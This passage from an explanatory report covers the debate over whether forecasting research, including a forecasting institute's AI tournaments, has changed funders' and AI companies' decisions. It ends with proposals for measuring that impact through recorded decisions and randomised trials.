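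Rosenberg's most specific public example is a funding decision. The 2022 tournament's forecasts suggested that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and that progress on them was not a crux in disputes about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament. The institute heard that its work had played a part in the decision. The funder did change how it spent money, but it might have reached the same conclusion by watching benchmark scores rise.

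Rosenberg also admits that most of the institute's experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, and that the institute has surveyed too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon. He says it also struggles to fit conditional forecasts to the choices officials face. He is uncertain whether the research will have enough impact, but thinks AI could make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and let officials use confidential documents in forecasting.

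One commenter replied that influencing AI companies' safety policies is no achievement if the policies are weak or the companies ignore them. The commenter also thought that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work in this area had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts largely agree. But this agreement does not rule out harm, because a company that trusted the two groups' shared forecast for the virology test would have prepared too slowly.

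A commenter on *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* would rather fund projects such as *AI 2027*, mainly for the new ways of thinking about the future that they introduce. The joint statement gives this view some support, since the two teams found their common policies through conversation, without having to score a forecast.

### What evidence would settle it

A defender in the discussion *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* asks what result would count as enough. Even a small one might be enough, given the sums involved. If safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics are worth $90 billion a year, introducing them one day earlier is worth about $250 million, more than twice what the critic says the movement has spent on forecasting. This assumes that AI helps attackers as much as estimated and that the research led to the safeguards being introduced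 earlier. The critic distrusts arguments that multiply a small chance by a large number, because people are bad at estimating small chances.

Better records would help more than another estimate of this kind. Officials could write down what they plan to do and why before they see a forecast, then record afterward whether it changed the plan. The institute says it has shown confidential examples to its funders, who assessed them. A reviewer with no stake in the answer could examine the same examples and publish only the totals, such as how many decisions changed and how much money they involved. If almost none had changed, the critic would have a strong case.

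Even a long list of changed decisions would not show that the decisions had improved. To test that, a funder could give its staff forecasts for a random half of a large set of similar grant applications, and later compare how the chosen projects turned out. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, commented on *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that she knew of no randomised trials of forecasting's impact but was working on one.
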